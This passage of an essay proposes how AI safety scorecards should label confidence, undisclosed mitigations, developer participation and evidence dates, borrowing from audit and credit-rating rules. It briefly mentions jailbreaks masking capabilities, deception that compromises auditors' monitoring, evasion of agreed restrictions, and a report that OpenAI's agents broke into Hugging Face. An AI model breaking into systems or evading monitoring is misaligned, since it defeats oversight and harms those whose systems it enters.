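Until assessors run such comparisons, nobody can correct a score based on public documents for what they omit. Assessors can still show readers what is missing. They can state what the score measures, mark undisclosed practices separately from absent ones, give a range, date the evidence, describe the developer's part in the assessment, and say what would change the result. Auditors, credit rating agencies and AI evaluators already take or recommend versions of most of these steps.

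### Name the subject and the level of confidence

A score of 40% next to a company's name could describe its models' capabilities, their residual risk, or the share of recommended practices the company has published. The assessor should state in the label what the score measures, because readers who have to guess may well choose the broadest meaning. The Future of Life Institute generally describes its index as an evaluation of safety practices, but it also writes in its executive summary that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", which a reader could easily take as a finding about Mistral's models.

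How confident an assessor can be also depends on what is being scored. A company's safety framework is complete evidence of what the company promises in it, but very poor evidence of how much risk remains in the company's products.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for reporting an auditor's confidence. The conclusions in the table paraphrase their examples.

| Level | Time and evidence | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could still miss |
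|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's internals; all mitigations removable; decision records; interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
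| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | "The company has no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | "The company is complying with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

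When the scale was published in January 2026, its creators considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research. The levels describe only confidence in a finding, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In accounting, assurance is usually either reasonable or limited. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that allows a positive conclusion, such as that a company's accounts give a true and fair view. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and typically reports only finding nothing to suggest that the accounts were wrong. The example conclusions for AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ in much the same way.

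Finding no problem is informative only if the assessor looked where a problem would show. An assessor who has read only public documents hasn't tested the filters or seen the monitoring logs, so their score doesn't provide even limited assurance about how well the mitigations work. Brundage and colleagues don't name a level for such a score, but their definitions put it below AAL-1. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR read the unredacted report and interviewed employees for that review. A scorecard can label a score from public documents "public documents only, below AAL-1".

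By one very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would therefore cost about $2.7 million to $5.4 million, and every company would have to agree. Scores from public documents will probably remain common for a while, if only because they are cheaper and don't need the companies' permission.

### Report missing evidence as missing

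An assessor who looks for a mitigation and finds nothing should write "not disclosed", and should write "absent" only if the company or another source has established that the mitigation doesn't exist. Separate marks let readers see which of these the assessor found, whereas a 0% from SaferAI or an F from the Future of Life Institute's panel could mean either.

An assessor who separates absent mitigations from undisclosed ones can easily calculate the range of possible scores. Company A, the hypothetical developer with four documented mitigations, one absent and five undisclosed, has between four and nine of the ten, so its score is between 40% and 90%. Any single number within that range is an estimate, and the assessor should publish the assumptions behind it.

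Letter grades based on expert judgement have no such formula. The Future of Life Institute could instead ask its reviewers for the lowest and highest grades they think they might give if they knew what the company hadn't disclosed, and publish both. It currently publishes overall scores to two decimal places, which suggests far more precision than the evidence supports. For example, Z.ai scores only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. If one of four reviewers lowered Z.ai's grade in a single domain by one step, its overall score would fall by 0.0125, slightly more than the published gap.

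Financial auditors have standard ways to report missing evidence. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets them out in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*. When an auditor can't get enough evidence, the type of opinion depends on how much an undetected error could affect the accounts. If the effects could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the matter. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor doesn't express an opinion on the accounts.

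An auditor needs sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong in a material and pervasive way to issue an adverse opinion. Giving a company an F for safety because it has published nothing is like issuing an adverse opinion when the evidence supports only a disclaimer.

IAASA treats effects as pervasive if, for example, they aren't confined to particular items or could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts. Half of Company A's mitigations are undisclosed, which is surely a substantial proportion. By analogy, an assessor should report the mitigations that A has documented but disclaim any opinion on whether its mitigations are adequate overall. If A had left only its query limits undisclosed, an exception for those limits might be enough. But a single gap can also be pervasive. If A's only undisclosed mitigation were the security of its weights, the assessor still couldn't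 say much about A's protection as a whole, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without A's filters or account monitoring.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. An AI assessor who can't estimate a company's overall risk should be similarly careful about giving one area a reassuring risk grade in the same report. The assessor can still count published practices, as long as the count isn't presented as part of a risk estimate. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must also explain why the evidence was missing, and must write that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts instead of that the accounts "have been audited". The publisher of an index could likewise say that it reviewed a company's public documents, without claiming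 to have assessed the company's safety.

The comparison with accounting is limited because financial auditors judge accounts against an agreed reporting framework. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no set of audit criteria that is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. AI assessors therefore have to decide for themselves which gaps are material, and they should publish those decisions.

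### Say what part the developer played

An unsolicited credit rating is the closest financial equivalent to a score that a developer didn't ask for. Article 10(5) of the EU's Regulation 1060/2009 (EUR-Lex, 2024, text consolidated to 9 January 2024) requires a rating agency to identify such a rating as unsolicited and to state prominently whether the rated body or a related third party took part in the rating process. The agency must also state whether it had access to the body's accounts, management and other relevant internal documents, and must use a clearly different colour code for the rating.

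Unsolicited credit ratings tend to be lower than solicited ones, for reasons that researchers find hard to separate. Labeling a rating as unsolicited lets investors allow for this difference without the agency having to work out why it exists.

The rule separates taking part from giving access, which would be useful for AI scores too. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the survey, but the institute doesn't list confidential internal documents among its evidence. It could label those five "took part, no internal documents" and the other four "did not take part, no internal documents". The index's results table already has a row for survey responses, so the institute would only need to add the part about documents.

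The assessor should also state whether the developer could correct errors before publication. In the 2025 transparency index, scores rose by 9.7 points on average after companies responded to a first version. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct facts, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, with controls to stop them from unduly influencing the result. The assessor would record the companies' responses so that readers could see their objections. The Future of Life Institute describes no such stage in its method. It gave its reviewers the grading sheets on 3 June 2026, the day it stopped collecting evidence.

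When management withholds evidence, an auditor must ask it to lift the restriction and then try to get the evidence another way before qualifying the audit opinion. An AI assessor can similarly ask the developer a specific question, search other sources, and publish the question if it remains unanswered. Readers learn much more from "The company declined to say whether anyone outside it has tested its monitoring" than from a blank.

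Some errors will emerge only after publication. Under Article 8 of the same EU regulation, an agency that finds an error in its rating method must immediately tell the affected bodies and the EU's markets regulator, and must publish the error if it affects any ratings. AI indexes have no equivalent duty but could adopt one.

### Date the evidence and say what would change the score

The AI Safety Index came out in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its evidence ends on 3 June. A reader who consults it in December needs to know that date, or they might think OpenAI's grade takes the attack into account. An assessor should also name the model version behind any claim about a model, since a developer can release a new version or loosen a filter within weeks.

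Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want a finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The EU regulation requires agencies to review most credit ratings at least once a year, and particularly after a material change. A yearly review alone would be far too slow for an AI model, but the rule about material changes would work well for one.

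How precise an assessor can be depends on what the developer publishes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for the tests in system cards, which they developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain:

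- which threat the test relates to, with an example question and answer
- how they built and graded the test, and how many questions it has
- which exact version of the model they tested, how they drew out its abilities, and which mitigations were active
- how the model scored, over how many runs and with how much uncertainty
- how humans performed, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense
- what they concluded, what would prove them wrong, and how long they had to interpret the results before release

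Stating which mitigations were active is important because refusals and filters can hide what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone jailbroke it.

They also recommend that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the system card. A scorecard could then mark an item as "withheld, confirmed by a third party", which is much better evidence than "not disclosed".

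STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could satisfy every item by fully describing a bad test. It also doesn't cover how well account monitoring or security works. But it gives outsiders a consistent way to find gaps in a system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to compare three frontier model reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard did, so any gaps show what developers left out when they had no checklist to follow, rather than a failure to comply.

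An assessor who scores a developer from public documents can also say what would prove the score wrong, by listing the missing evidence and stating in advance how each piece would change the result. The developer then knows what to publish, and readers can check that the assessor didn't raise the standard after the developer had met it.

### A scorecard entry for Company A

Company A's entry might look like this, with invented mitigations, dates and correspondence.

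| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is scored | Whether Company A has ten listed mitigations for its model A-1, August 2026 version. The score doesn't measure how well they work, what the model can do, or how much risk remains. |
| Documented as present | Refusal training, input filter, output filter, limits on the number of queries |
| Documented as absent | Identity checks |
| Not disclosed | Training data filtering, account monitoring, security of the weights, controls on internal use, a plan for responding to incidents |
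| Result | 40–90% of the ten mitigations |
| Best estimate | 54–62%, if each undisclosed mitigation starts with even odds of existing and 20–60% of companies that have such a mitigation publish it |
| Evidence | Public documents up to 1 September 2026; no internal documents and no testing; below AAL-1 |
| The company's part | The assessor sent Company A a draft and gave it three weeks to reply. It corrected one error and declined to discuss the five undisclosed mitigations, citing security. |
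| What would change the result | Proof that an undisclosed mitigation exists would raise the lower end by 10 points. Proof that it doesn't would reduce the upper end by 10. Proof that a documented mitigation doesn't exist would reduce both ends by 10. |
| Valid until | Company A releases a new version, changes a listed mitigation or has a serious incident, or 1 March 2027, whichever comes first |
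| Opinion on residual risk | None, because Company A hasn't disclosed half of the mitigations and the assessor hasn't tested any |

Company B's score of 60% falls inside Company A's range, so the entry doesn't rank the two. The entry also relies on A's own account of the four documented mitigations. A more cautious assessor could write "claimed" instead of "documented", or lower the bottom of the range in case a claim is false.

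Few people will reprint all of this, so the assessor also needs a one-sentence version: "Company A has documented four of ten mitigations, lacks one, and hasn't disclosed the other five." Readers can work out the range from this.

### How the press repeated the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gives its grades on page 2 of its report and discusses their limits clearly, but only on page 14. The table compares the full report with the institute's two-page summary and three news reports.

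| Where the grades appeared | Kind of evidence | Who didn't answer the survey | Date the evidence ends | Warning that poor disclosure may look like poor practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-page summary | Yes | In the results table | No | No |
| Axios | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AFP, on NDTV's website | Yes, in one sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Shinmun | No | No | No | No |

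The Future of Life Institute left the most important qualification out of its two-page summary, before any journalist got involved. In the summary, the institute promises to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", but it concedes in the full report that it can't independently verify companies' individual claims, which makes that promise hard to keep.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gives the fullest account of the three. It explains that the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. It also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, which is fair to mention because the grades depend on expert judgement.

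The AFP report on NDTV swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai in the index's ranking, listing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. It then contradicts itself by placing xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek. It also reports that all nine companies are failing on existential threats. The panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", but only six companies got an F in that domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D.

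*AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, presents the index as an evaluation of the companies' safety. It lists all six domains but not the evidence the panel used. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, the journalist Krishan (2026) goes further. He opens his newsletter by saying that independent experts consider Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", though he puts "safest" in quotation marks in the headline and is setting up a contrast with reports about military use of the company's technology. The experts had given Anthropic the highest of nine grades for its practices, but they hadn't compared the safety of every AI company in the world.

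These three news reports may not be typical, but they suggest that qualifications need to be very close to the grade. The full report gives the evidence date in its executive summary, but none of the news reports repeated it, so even the summary may not be close enough. The institute could print "C+ for public safety practices, survey answered, evidence to 3 June 2026" wherever Anthropic's grade appears. Journalists could still shorten that, but they would have to do so deliberately.

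### Would careful labels weaken the pressure on developers?

The institute's two-page summary describes one aim of the index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A C+ is easier to repeat, and more embarrassing for the company, than a range with a list of exceptions. If careful labels reduced that pressure, developers might disclose less, and later scores would rest on even less evidence.

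Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them had taken part, whereas there was little or no interest at first. This is some evidence that the index influences companies, although it comes from the institute itself and xAI has stopped answering the survey. It doesn't show that the influence depends on leaving out the qualifications.

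The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better test, because it is presented as a measure of disclosure only. Developers still published new information for both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so a score limited to disclosure can get companies to disclose more. But the index's totals are single numbers out of 100, so its success doesn't show that developers would respond as well to ranges.

A bare grade also makes it easier for a company to dismiss the result. After receiving an F, Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts, because businesses using its open-weight models can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to an overall safety grade. It would be a much weaker answer to a list of questions Mistral hadn't answered, especially because Tegmark told AFP, in the report on NDTV, that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times".

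Ranges can preserve most of the incentive to disclose. The lower end is the score a company would get if the assessor gave zero for any mitigation the company didn't mention, so an index could rank companies by their lower ends under the heading "documented mitigations". Company A would rank below Company B, whose range is 40% to 60%, and could overtake it by documenting three more mitigations. The upper end of A's range would show that A may already have them.

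The objection is strongest for a company that publishes nothing. Its range would be 0–100%, which readers might take as the assessor's failure to find out. Experiments on disclosure suggest that many people would also guess too high a score. The assessor should say first that it has no opinion, and give the range later. Under IAASA's standard, a disclaimer of opinion is the stronger warning, used when a qualified opinion couldn't "communicate the gravity of the situation". An index could likewise replace the letter grade with "No opinion: the company disclosed none of the ten mitigations and didn't answer our questions."
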